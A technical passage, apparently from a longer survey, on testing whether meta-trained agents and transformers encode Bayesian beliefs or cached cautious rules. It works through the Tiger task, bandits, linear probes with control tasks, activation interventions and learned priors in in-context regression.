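State-machine simulation could reveal some heuristics by the direction in which it fails. The lead agent from the earlier calculation accepts the unfamiliar option once successes outnumber failures by five, so its state is a single number. The counts determine that number, so the reference-to-network translation works perfectly. The network-to-reference translation fails because the lead omits information needed for the posterior. A lead of zero could mean no evidence at all or ten successes and ten failures. Mikulik and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which the networks seem to retain more information than the posterior requires.

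A heuristic inside a large network would be harder to find. Suppose a network with a memory of 512 numbers has learned to wait for five successes in a row. Because of the reservoir effect, an experimenter could probably still read the full counts from its memory, so the state error would be low. The output error could be low too, because the rule sacrifices so little reward. In the earlier example, the streak agent lost 0.0007 in reward on the tenth trial, less than the reward gap of the trained networks in any of the four bandits. The network might well fail in the reference-to-network direction, but networks that played almost perfectly also failed in that direction.

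The shared stream creates a further problem if a cautious network always plays safe, because the reference agent's beliefs about the unfamiliar option then never change. Every state of the network maps to the same belief without error, whatever the network has learned and whatever prior the reference agent holds. A reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues asked whether the results would differ if the optimal agent generated the stream. That wouldn't help in the 20-round example, because the optimal agent also plays safe.

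Mikulik and colleagues recognize that the main difficulty in applying their method more widely is generating histories that cover enough of the possible experiences. For a cautious agent, that means forcing evidence on it, including histories where rival rules lead to different choices. It would also be better to compare choices directly wherever the reference agent strictly prefers one option, and to report each history separately, so that an average reward doesn't hide a rare but revealing error.

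Whether these results scale up is also uncertain. One reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues noted that the bandit networks needed 100 million training steps for a problem whose ideal solution is smooth and simple, and doubted that this success was much evidence about complex tasks. The meta-reviewer, who recommended acceptance, likewise thought that tasks with exact solutions seemed "fundamentally different from problems of real significance". The simulation method doesn't require a Bayes-optimal partner, though. Where nobody can compute the ideal agent, an experimenter could still compare a cautious network with one trained on the same tasks with forced openings, and see whether the first network's memory separates the histories that make the second one change its choice.

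## The Tiger task: cautious listening with and without a belief state

The bandits in the previous section had no safe option, so a network could show caution only through its choice of arm. The Tiger task has a separate cautious action, listening. The agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hear the tiger behind one of the doors, usually the right one. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo et al., 2025) uses the task to compare two kinds of meta-trained agent, which often earn the same return with different internal states.

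### How many clues justify opening a door

If the treasure is behind a door with probability p, opening that door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

on average. This is positive only if p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. Before any clue p is 0.5, and opening a door loses 45 on average.

Suppose each clue is right with probability a. A clue that points left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by a/(1 − a), and a clue that points right divides them by the same number. Opposite clues therefore cancel, so only the *net* number of clues matters, which is how many more point to one side than to the other. The table gives the probability that the tiger is on the side with more clues and the treasure is behind the other door.

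| Net clues | Accuracy 0.7 | Accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.996 |

Opening a door has a positive expected reward after three net clues at accuracy 0.7 and after two at accuracy 0.8. The best policy is a little more cautious, because listening for one more clue can raise the expected reward further. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Kuo and colleagues use, and no time limit, an ideal agent waits for four net clues at accuracy 0.7 and three at 0.8.

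Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) solved a version of the game that continues after a door opens, with the tiger placed behind a random door each time. At accuracy 0.85, the agent should wait for two net clues. At 0.65, it should wait for five, although four are enough for a positive expected payoff. *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (2025) gives three net clues for accuracy 0.85. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.95, two is best if the game continues after a door opens, and three is best if it ends there, because listening then doesn't delay another round. An experimenter who compared an agent with the solution to the wrong game could mistake optimal play for recklessness or excessive caution.

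Kaelbling and colleagues also show that an agent can follow the best policy without storing a probability. They draw the policy as a small graph in which each node names an action and each clue leads to another node, so the agent only has to remember its current node. While the tiger stays put, an agent that opens a door at a certain net count of clues and one that opens a door above a certain probability make the same choice after every possible sequence of clues, like the lead agent and the Bayesian agent in the earlier calculation.

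Cruder counting rules can be detected from behavior. With a listening accuracy of 0.7, a rule of "open after three clues for the same side" would open the right-hand door after left, right, left, right, left, although the net count is only one and opening loses 23 on average. A rule of "open after three in a row" would keep listening after left, left, right, left, left, just as it would after two left clues, even though the probability that the tiger is on the left has reached 0.927.

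### When the tiger can move

Kuo and colleagues also use a version in which the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at each step. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, it becomes

0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

before the next clue arrives. This pulls b towards one half, so old clues gradually lose their value and the order of the clues matters.

Suppose the accuracy is 0.8 and the experimenter keeps both doors locked for the first four clues. The sequences left, left, left, right (LLLR) and right, left, left, left (RLLL) both have a net count of two in favor of the left. With a fixed tiger, the probability that it is on the left is 0.94 after either sequence. With a moving tiger, it is 0.61 after LLLR and 0.93 after RLLL. An agent that opens at a net count of two would open the right-hand door after both sequences, while an agent that tracks the belief would open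 it only after RLLL. The doors must stay locked because an agent free to choose might open one after the first two lefts.

This test detects a plain count, but a count that fades at each step and has a ceiling could pass it, because it would behave much like the belief. The belief also has a ceiling. At accuracy 0.7, no run of clues raises the probability above 0.924, and it takes five clues in a row for the same side to raise it above 0.909.

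### Memory trained on reward or on prediction

In both agents, a recurrent memory with 256 units summarizes the history, and a narrow layer called the *bottleneck* passes four numbers to the part that chooses actions. In the *reward-trained* agent, which uses the RL² method from the earlier bandit experiments, reward alone trains the whole network. In the *prediction-trained* agent, the memory learns to predict the next observation and reward, given the action. Reward trains only the part that chooses actions, not the memory.

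The prediction-trained agent's bottleneck also works differently. Its four numbers describe a probability distribution over two hidden quantities, and training penalizes the network for moving this distribution far from where it was one step earlier. This discourages the network from storing details that don't improve its predictions.

Predicting clues should favor a belief state. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left and a is the accuracy of each clue, the next clue points left with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With a fixed tiger and an accuracy of 0.7, that probability is 0.638 after two net clues pointing left and 0.671 after three. An ideal agent keeps listening in both cases, so its immediate choice doesn't show which belief it holds, but a network has to distinguish the two beliefs to predict the next clue accurately.

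Training an agent to predict its observations helps only if they carry information about the hidden state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer hidden automata, simple machines whose state changes in a fixed way with each symbol. In two of the tasks, predicting the symbols did not help. In a harder task, which required tracking a remainder after division by five, an extra signal identified the state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Training the network to predict this signal raised its reward on longer episodes from 61% to 80% of the best achievable.

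In the Tiger task, the agent gets a clue every time it listens, so even a very cautious agent has something to predict, unlike the earlier agent that always took the safe option. Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, warn that methods that learn by reconstructing rewards struggle when rewards are rare.

### Equal returns, different states

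Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return with a fixed tiger at either accuracy, and with a moving tiger at accuracy 0.8. Kuo and colleagues then compared the agents' internal states with the Bayesian belief by state-machine simulation, the two-way translation that Mikulik and colleagues had used. They let the optimal agent generate the histories, which a reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' work had asked about.

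In these three settings, a translator could read the belief from either agent's bottleneck almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.001 for the reward-trained agent and about 0.003 or less for the prediction-trained one. A researcher who used only a probe would have had no reason to prefer the prediction-trained agent. The agents differed when the translator had to reconstruct the bottleneck from the belief.

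| Tiger task | State error, reward-trained | State error, prediction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Fixed, accuracy 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Moving, accuracy 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| Moving, accuracy 0.7 | 0.071 | 0.023 |

The reward-trained agent's bottleneck evidently varies in ways that the belief doesn't determine. So two agents can earn the same return and both encode the belief, even though only one has states that closely match it.

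The extra variation may not affect behavior, though. Kuo and colleagues also had each agent act on bottleneck states reconstructed from the belief alone, and measured how much its return changed. With a moving tiger at accuracy 0.8, this output error was 0.020 for both agents, so anything else in the reward-trained agent's bottleneck hardly affected its return on those histories.

The match is also close only in the bottleneck. In the 256-unit layer, the prediction-trained agent's state error in the same direction was between 0.14 and 0.37, so its full memory also contains much more than the belief.

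Allchin found that networks rarely earned high reward unless a probe could read the hidden state from them. This is at most weak evidence against the argument here, because both agents in the Tiger task would pass that kind of test. Allchin's automata also left no real uncertainty, since the observed symbols determined the state exactly.

A single reward function leaves much of an agent's internal model undetermined. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proposes that training on a rich enough variety of goals can determine the rest. In the Tiger task, an experimenter could vary the tiger's penalty and tell the agent its value. A penalty of 20 lowers the break-even probability for opening a door to 0.667, so one clue with accuracy 0.7 is enough. With a wide range of penalties, small differences in belief would change the best action in some episodes, so reward would favor an agent that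 tracks them.

### Tasks that only one agent mastered

With a moving tiger at accuracy 0.7, only the prediction-trained agent came close to the optimal return. The contrast was similar in the *oracle bandit*, which has eleven arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms is the target and pays 5, while the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the target's number, so a payoff of 0.3 means arm 3 is the target.

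An agent that pulls the oracle first and then the target five times gets a total reward of 25.55 on average, before discounting. An agent that tries the ordinary arms one by one and stays with the target if it turns up gets only 14.4. Pulling the oracle first gives the higher total even though the oracle's own average reward is 0.55, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary arm chosen at random.

The prediction-trained agent learned the best policy. The reward-trained agent learned to consult the oracle but didn't use the answer consistently. An experimenter who looked only at the first pull would conclude that both agents had learned the value of information. The bandit agents of Norman and Clune, by contrast, stopped exploring altogether.

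The translator could still read the target from the reward-trained agent's 256-unit layer with an error of 0.005, but the error at the bottleneck was 0.065, compared with 0.001 for the prediction-trained agent. The reward-trained agent had apparently stored the oracle's answer but did not reliably pass it to the part that chooses actions.

Kuo and colleagues tested which part of the prediction-trained agent's design led to its better states. Letting reward train the memory as well brought no consistent improvement, so they attribute the better states largely to prediction. In the harder tasks, however, removing the penalty on the bottleneck greatly increased the output error for states reconstructed from the belief. The error rose from 0.03 to 0.59 in the oracle bandit. With a moving tiger at accuracy 0.7, it rose from 0.02 to 0.32, with large differences between training runs.

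Prediction alone was therefore not enough in these tasks. The experiments did not include an agent with the same penalized bottleneck but a memory trained only on reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from prediction and how much from the pressure to store less.

### From accuracy 0.7 to accuracy 0.8

Kuo and colleagues tested whether better states help an agent generalize. They trained agents with a moving tiger at accuracy 0.7, then tested them at accuracy 0.8 without further training. The prediction-trained agent averaged a return of −15.94, which they describe as near-optimal, and the reward-trained agent averaged −25.56.

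The prediction-trained agent could transfer this well without adjusting to the clues' higher accuracy. Accuracy was always 0.7 in its training, so the corresponding Bayesian prior rules out every other accuracy. A Bayesian agent with this prior would keep its old threshold and keep multiplying the odds by 7/3 for each clue, although the correct factor is now 4. With a fixed tiger, it would wait for four net clues instead of three, and if the game ended with the first opening, this would lower its score by only about 0.9 points. The good transfer does suggest that the prediction-trained agent's internal code keeps working when clues agree more often than they did in training.

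The reward-trained agent had already fallen short at accuracy 0.7, which also weakens the comparison between the two agents. Some of its deficit at 0.8 may come from poor training rather than poor transfer. A fairer test would start with a task on which both agents do equally well, such as the fixed tiger.

The scores themselves raise a more serious problem. An agent that never opened a door would pay 1 at every step, and in an episode of 30 steps its discounted return would be

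−(1 − 0.95^30)/(1 − 0.95) ≈ −15.7.

An agent that always listens would get a return of −17.4 in a 40-step episode, and the episodes with a moving tiger lasted between 30 and 40 steps. The prediction-trained agent therefore did about as well as an agent that always listens, which needs no memory or belief.

Whether such a score can be near-optimal depends on whether the tiger can move between the last clue and the opening of a door. If it can't, an agent at accuracy 0.8 can do much better. It could listen twice, open a door if the clues agree and listen a third time if they don't, then start again. Even this crude policy would average −8.9 over 30 steps. If the tiger can move in that interval, the chance of finding the treasure never exceeds 0.872 at accuracy 0.8, or 0.839 at 0.7, so opening a door always loses more than 4 points on average, compared with 1 for listening. As long as the episode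 continues after a door opens, the best policy at both accuracies is then to listen at every step.

The reported score fits this second timing much better. If the task worked that way, the transfer test mostly measured how well each agent refrained from opening doors. The reward-trained agent's deficit of about 10 points is what it would lose by opening a door blindly once every two or three episodes. The prediction-trained agent probably didn't always listen either, because constant listening would give the same score every time, and its score has a reported spread of 3.82.

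In another transfer test, Kuo and colleagues trained agents on oracle bandits with targets among arms 1 to 5, then continued training them with targets among arms 6 to 10. The prediction-trained agent learned the new targets faster. This is evidence of a useful representation, but the agent's weights changed during the further training, so the result doesn't show how it updates within an episode.

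To test whether an agent revises its belief about the clues' accuracy, an experimenter would have to vary that accuracy in training. Suppose it is 0.6 in half the episodes and 0.9 in the other half, the tiger doesn't move within an episode, and the agent isn't told which accuracy applies. The net count of clues then no longer determines the probability that the tiger is on the left. After three clues for the left and none for the right, that probability is 0.94. After eight for the left and five for the right, the net count is still three, but the probability is only 0.78, because so much disagreement suggests that the clues are unreliable. An agent that revises its belief about accuracy should distinguish these histories, while an agent that follows the net count would treat them alike.

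### Does the belief cause the listening?

Most of this evidence is correlational. Changing how the memory was trained brought the states closer to the Bayesian belief, and on the hardest tasks it also raised the return. But the change in training could have caused both improvements separately. Substituting reconstructed states is closer to a causal test, and it suggests that the information in the belief is enough for most of an agent's return. It doesn't show that raising the encoded probability of danger makes the agent listen longer.

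*Belief-State Engine* (2026) changes the belief directly, but in the prompt of a language model playing the Tiger task rather than inside the network. Given the exact posterior, the model succeeded in 95% of runs and had a positive average return. Without the posterior, its average return was negative, whether or not it tracked its belief in words.

In another condition, the posterior in the prompt stayed at even odds regardless of the clues. In 23 of 25 episodes, the model was still listening when time ran out. Someone who saw only its actions could easily have taken this for a fixed rule against opening doors, but the same model did open doors when the posterior in its prompt changed with the clues.

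## Probes for belief states, and tests of whether the agent uses them

In the last Tiger experiment, the experimenters could change the model's belief by editing its prompt. A meta-trained agent usually has no such text to edit. If it has a belief about danger, that belief is in its activations, and an experimenter has to find it before testing whether it causes the agent's caution.

The usual tool is a *linear probe*. Let a be the list of activations at one point in the network after some history, and let b be the exact posterior after the same history, written as a list of probabilities. The probe is

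b ≈ Wa + c,

where the experimenter chooses the matrix W and the vector c to minimize the squared error over many histories. The network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so it does less of the work than the translator with three hidden layers that Mikulik and colleagues used. It can still do some, though. If a network merely stored each outcome in its own slot, a weighted sum would be enough to count the successes.

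### Beliefs as points in a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used linear probes to test a precise prediction about how a network should arrange its beliefs. They trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, processes with a hidden state that changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. One process had three states and three symbols (A, B and C). At each step, the state stayed the same with probability 0.9 and moved to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then produced its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

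An ideal forecaster initially gives each state a probability of 1/3. After an A, its belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a second A raises the first probability to 0.97. If a B follows the first A instead, the belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). A B followed by an A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so order matters, as it did with the moving tiger.

Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. If the network tracks the posterior, its activations may contain a copy of that pattern.

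The transformer had four layers and 64 activations at each position, and it learned only to forecast the next letter. Shai and colleagues used a probe on the final activations to find a plane in which the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in the belief. The fit was similar when they trained the probe on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe's predictions all fell near the center of the triangle.

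For this process, however, the belief can be computed from the correct next-letter forecast with a linear formula, so the probe might have read only the forecast the network was about to give.

Shai and colleagues addressed this with a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variance in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-bit forecasts. The network therefore distinguished between beliefs even when they implied the same next-bit forecast. But the probe recovered the beliefs only when applied to all the layers together, so a probe on one layer can miss a belief that the network represents. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer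 that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

Large language models show similar geometry for processes that appear only in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the beliefs. Probes fit shuffled or random beliefs very poorly.

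### Beliefs learned from reward

All of those networks learned to forecast under log loss, which favors an accurate posterior. Training on reward favors one less strongly. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measured how much of the posterior recurrent networks retain when they learn a *Q-function*, an estimate of the total future reward for each available action.

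In one task, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor and has to remember this for 50 steps. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated how many bits of information the network's memory contains about the exact belief (their *mutual information*). Mutual information rose during training, and networks with more of it tended to get higher returns (a correlation of 0.82). No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return.

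The total can be misleading, though. There are 102 possible states, so knowing the state exactly takes log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. Of these, 5.67 bits concern the agent's position and only one concerns the treasure. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot where the treasure was would still have more than 5 bits. An experimenter studying caution should therefore measure the information about danger separately.

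In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added hidden variables that had no effect on reward. During training, the networks encoded less information about these variables and more about the useful ones. An agent that always plays safe has no use for a belief about the unfamiliar option, so training on reward could discard that belief in the same way. A Q-function makes this loss less likely, because it has to estimate the value of actions the agent declines. This may be why the networks still encoded much of the belief when the researchers made the agents act at random, although they encoded less of it as the randomness increased.

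A network can also predict reward well without a recognizable belief. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on a task designed for mice, in which an odor usually precedes a drink by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version, no drink came in 10% of trials, so the animal could not be sure whether to keep waiting. The networks learned to predict future reward, and a linear probe explained 67% of the variance in the exact beliefs, compared with 41% for untrained networks. But networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, and their states resembled the beliefs much less.

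The high score for untrained networks is another case of the reservoir effect seen in the bandits. Hennig and colleagues could better tell trained networks from untrained ones by tracking how the activity changed over time. After an odor, the belief that a drink is coming should last until the latest possible delivery time and then disappear. Networks that had experienced missing drinks returned to their resting state at about that time. Networks trained on the version in which the drink always came took longer, and their timing varied more, because nothing in their training had determined what to do when it didn't come.

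An agent can use evidence flexibly without representing a posterior in textbook form. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer to find hidden rewards in new environments, given a record of someone else's exploration. In small grids, it performed almost as well as possible once the record included a single reward, and it often found shortcuts absent from the record. Its method matched neither of the standard kinds of reinforcement learning. It stored intermediate results in memory and retrieved them when choosing an action. These results are cached, but the network computes them from evidence in the current task, whereas a cached cautious heuristic comes from earlier training. A probe designed for a particular posterior might not detect them.

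### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues designed tasks, which they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*, to rule out lookup tables. These tasks also show how close a network's forecasts can come to the exact answer. They mainly compared the *entropy* (uncertainty, measured in bits) of the network's forecast with that of the exact forecast. When the network had to infer a new one-to-one mapping, the average error was 0.003 bits. When it had to track a hidden state, the error was 0.000075 bits over the 20 steps used in training, 0.013 bits over 30 steps and 0.029 bits over 50.

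Entropy alone would be a poor test of caution, because a 10% chance of danger and a 90% chance have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full forecasts. For the hidden-state task, they report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation distance (the amount of probability in the wrong place) of 0.018. These can't both be averages over the same forecasts, because a divergence that small limits the distance to 0.015, even under the larger of the two usual definitions. The forecasts match closely by either measure, but perhaps less closely than a divergence of 0.00011 would imply.

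Networks of matching size with neither attention nor memory received the whole sequence at once and failed, with errors of 1.85 bits on the mappings and about 0.4 bits on the hidden states. But attention is not essential. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, came within 0.009 bits on the mappings, though it failed on the hidden states. Mamba, a newer design without attention, had an error of 0.024 bits on the hidden states, about half that of the transformer in the same comparison (0.049). That transformer was about the same size as the one with an error of 0.000075 bits, so training and design details can change the error several hundredfold.

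Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but can't follow something that changes. The recurrent agents in the Tiger task did follow a moving tiger, but it always moved with the same probability. In the wind tunnel, the network has to read new transition probabilities in every sequence, which may be the harder part.

One modified transformer had attention switched off in its last two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at the training length, but grew to 0.56 bits over 30 steps and 1.79 bits over 50. Someone who tested both transformers only on 20-step sequences could easily have concluded that they used the same procedure.

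These experiments mostly support the claim that the networks forecast as if they held accurate beliefs. The networks take no actions, so the close match doesn't show whether an agent would use an equally accurate belief when deciding whether to hold back.

### Probes that do the work themselves

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any set of labels, whether or not the network represents them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a *control task*, each word gets a random label, which the network has no reason to encode, so a probe that predicts these labels well must have memorized them. The check compares the two scores:

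selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, and more selective. Shai and colleagues used shuffled beliefs for a similar purpose.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels can be an unnatural comparison. A control task always gives "love" the same label, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize words, which is not what the real task requires.

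A control for a probe of caution should preserve whatever the probe might use instead of the belief, most likely time. During a run of harmless outcomes, the posterior probability of danger falls with every trial, so a probe that only read the trial number would seem to track it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem with probes that predict whether copying an internal state into another run of a language model will succeed, because states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. For a cautious agent, an experimenter could shuffle the posteriors among histories of the same length.

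### Beliefs that are present but unused

Even a perfect control task can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) built networks that made it easy to see the difference between encoding a variable and using it. Each network received examples of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule, such as a linear function with unknown weights, and predicted the output for a new input. An ordinary transformer could compare the new input directly with the examples. A modified version first had to compress the examples into a short summary, then predict the output from the summary and the new input.

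The summary often contained the correct hidden variable, yet the modified network did no better than the ordinary one on inputs from a much wider range than in training. Its performance on those inputs improved a lot when Mittal and colleagues supplied the true formula for turning the variable into a prediction. The network had inferred the right variable but hadn't learned to use it properly outside the training range. Similarly, a cautious agent might have an accurate belief about danger and still make the wrong choice when the reward for the safe option is unusually large or small.

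Language models may leave some of a belief unused even on ordinary inputs. Balcells and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically forecast about as accurately as a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, readouts trained on the model's activations predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did.

A probe can also read a real belief from activations that have no influence on the output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to change the belief of the three-letter network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They made the smallest change to the activations that would shift the probe's reading by a chosen amount, then compared the network's new forecast with the one the new belief implied.

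| Method of finding the belief | Squared error in reading it | Squared error of the forecast after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Linear probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained directly on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the belief most accurately, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the forecast. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of variation,

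weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while an unused direction has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. Raising its reading by 0.3 then moves the useful direction by only 0.0015. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.099, and the same change in the reading moves the useful direction by 0.58.

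In the real network, more than 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay along a single direction in which the activations barely varied. Testing on new sequences didn't reveal this fault, because the ordinary probe still predicted the belief about ten times more accurately than the penalized probe.

If suppressing the direction that seems to track danger leaves an agent as cautious as before, the probe may have found a direction that the network doesn't use. To avoid this, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best. The experimenter then needs to use fresh histories to test a prediction that wasn't used to choose the penalty. Otherwise, a direction that only switches the agent from "decline" to "accept" could be mistaken for one that represents a belief.

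### Changing a belief inside a network

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) come close to the kind of intervention that a study of caution needs. They trained transformers to forecast the joint behavior of two simple automata that react to each other. The networks represented the belief about each automaton in a separate part of their activations. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one automaton with one from a different history. This swap moved the forecast about 98% of the way from its value without the swap to the Bayesian forecast for the new combination of beliefs.

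They also mixed the old and new beliefs in different proportions and got intermediate forecasts, which is evidence against a simple switch between two stored answers. However, the method didn't work for every process they tried.

Balcells and colleagues made similar changes in language models, replacing or shifting the belief over the last ten letters of the prompt. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's forecasts matched those implied by the new belief about as closely as the unmodified model's forecasts matched the truth. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds an untrained transformer as a comparison for such tests.

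Changing the belief in early layers worked less well. Later layers often restored the original belief, presumably because the letters that supported it were still in the prompt. An experimenter who intervened at too early a layer in a cautious transformer could therefore wrongly conclude that its belief had no effect.

Since the next-letter forecast is a linear function of the belief, changing the belief usually changes any representation of the forecast too. Balcells and colleagues therefore changed the belief in ways that left the next-letter forecast the same. They could still detect the new belief in later layers, but couldn't establish whether it affected forecasts of letters further ahead.

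### Replacing a frightened belief with a reassured one

The networks in these intervention studies only made forecasts. To test caution, an experimenter needs an agent that makes choices. The experimenter also needs two histories that imply different levels of danger but match on the features the rival rules use. The earlier calculation, with its safe payoff of 0.5 and Beta(2,6) prior, provides a suitable pair.

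The frightened history is five failures followed by four successes, and the reassured history is four successes, one failure and four more successes. Both contain nine outcomes and end with the same five, so an agent that counts only the current streak, or looks only at recent outcomes, treats them alike. But the posterior means differ: 6/17, or 0.35, after the frightened history and 10/17, or 0.59, after the reassured one. About one task in 1,100 opens with the frightened history and one in 1,900 with the reassured history, so a long training run would include both many times.

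The experimenter runs the agent through the frightened history, then replaces only the part of its activations that encodes the posterior with the corresponding part from the reassured history. Replacing a recurrent network's whole memory would prove nothing, because that memory holds everything the network retains from the past. The network would behave as if it had experienced the reassured history, whatever rule it followed.

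If the belief causes the caution, the agent should now accept the unfamiliar option. A change of choice is weak evidence by itself, because interfering with almost any part of the network might cause one. The size of the effect is more informative. If the agent learned to respond to different safe payoffs in training, the experimenter can find the payoff at which it switches. That payoff should rise from 0.35 to 0.59. An equal mixture of the two beliefs should put it at 0.47, and the reverse replacement should lower it from 0.59 to 0.35. Exchanging beliefs between two histories with the same counts in a different order should change nothing.

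An agent would fail this test if, after the replacement, it accepted the unfamiliar option even when the safe one yielded 0.9. The experimenter would probably have disabled its caution rather than changed its belief. Emneby and colleagues also cite a warning from Makelov and others that unnatural activations can engage pathways the network never normally uses. Taking both beliefs from real histories reduces this risk, but combining the belief from one history with the other activations from another can still produce a state that never occurs naturally.

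The experimenter can then show the agent one more failure. An agent that updates from the new belief should switch at a safe payoff of 10/18, or 0.56, while one that has reverted to its original belief should switch at 6/18, or 0.33. This is easiest to test in a recurrent network, which carries the new belief forward in its memory. A transformer can attend to the original outcomes and recompute the old belief, so the experimenter may have to repeat the replacement at every later step, updating the inserted belief each time. That would test whether the belief controls the choice, but not whether the network updates it.

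Designers can make the belief easier to find. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a recurrent agent whose policy takes two explicit quantities as input, one for what the agent believes and one for how uncertain it is. An experimenter could change either directly, without a probe. But the uncertainty quantity may not be a posterior variance, so the experimenter would still have to compare it with the reference agent's posterior variance on histories chosen to separate the two explanations.

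## Transformers trained on few or many tasks: reading back the prior

The tests in the previous section compared a network with a posterior the experimenter had worked out from the task distribution. But the same training tasks can suggest two different priors. Suppose engineers draw eight unfamiliar options from the Beta(2,6) distribution, each with its own chance θ of success, and reuse those eight in every training episode. The trained network could treat them as the only options that exist, or as a sample from a wider range. The difference matters for caution because only one option in sixteen from this distribution has a θ above 0.5, so there is a 60% chance that none of the eight does. A network that treats those eight as the only options would then never prefer the unfamiliar option to a safe payoff of 0.5, even after a thousand successes in a row.

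This network's choices look like those of a network with a fixed rule against the unfamiliar option, but it may be following Bayes' rule exactly. So finding out whether an agent has a prior or a cached rule partly means finding out which prior it has.

### Memorizing and generalizing priors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with transformers that solve regression problems. Each task is a list of eight hidden weights. The network sees up to sixteen examples, each with eight input numbers and an output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. It has to predict each output from the inputs and the earlier examples. Before training, the experimenters drew M lists of weights from a standard normal distribution. They then trained only on those M tasks, with new inputs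 and noise in every sequence.

They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. The *memorizing* predictor gives each of the M training tasks the same prior probability and any other task none. After some examples, it weights task i in proportion to

exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that this task's weights would have made so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The *generalizing* predictor takes the whole normal distribution as its prior. Its estimate of the weights is

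(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this as ridge regression. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor has the lowest on new tasks from the normal distribution.

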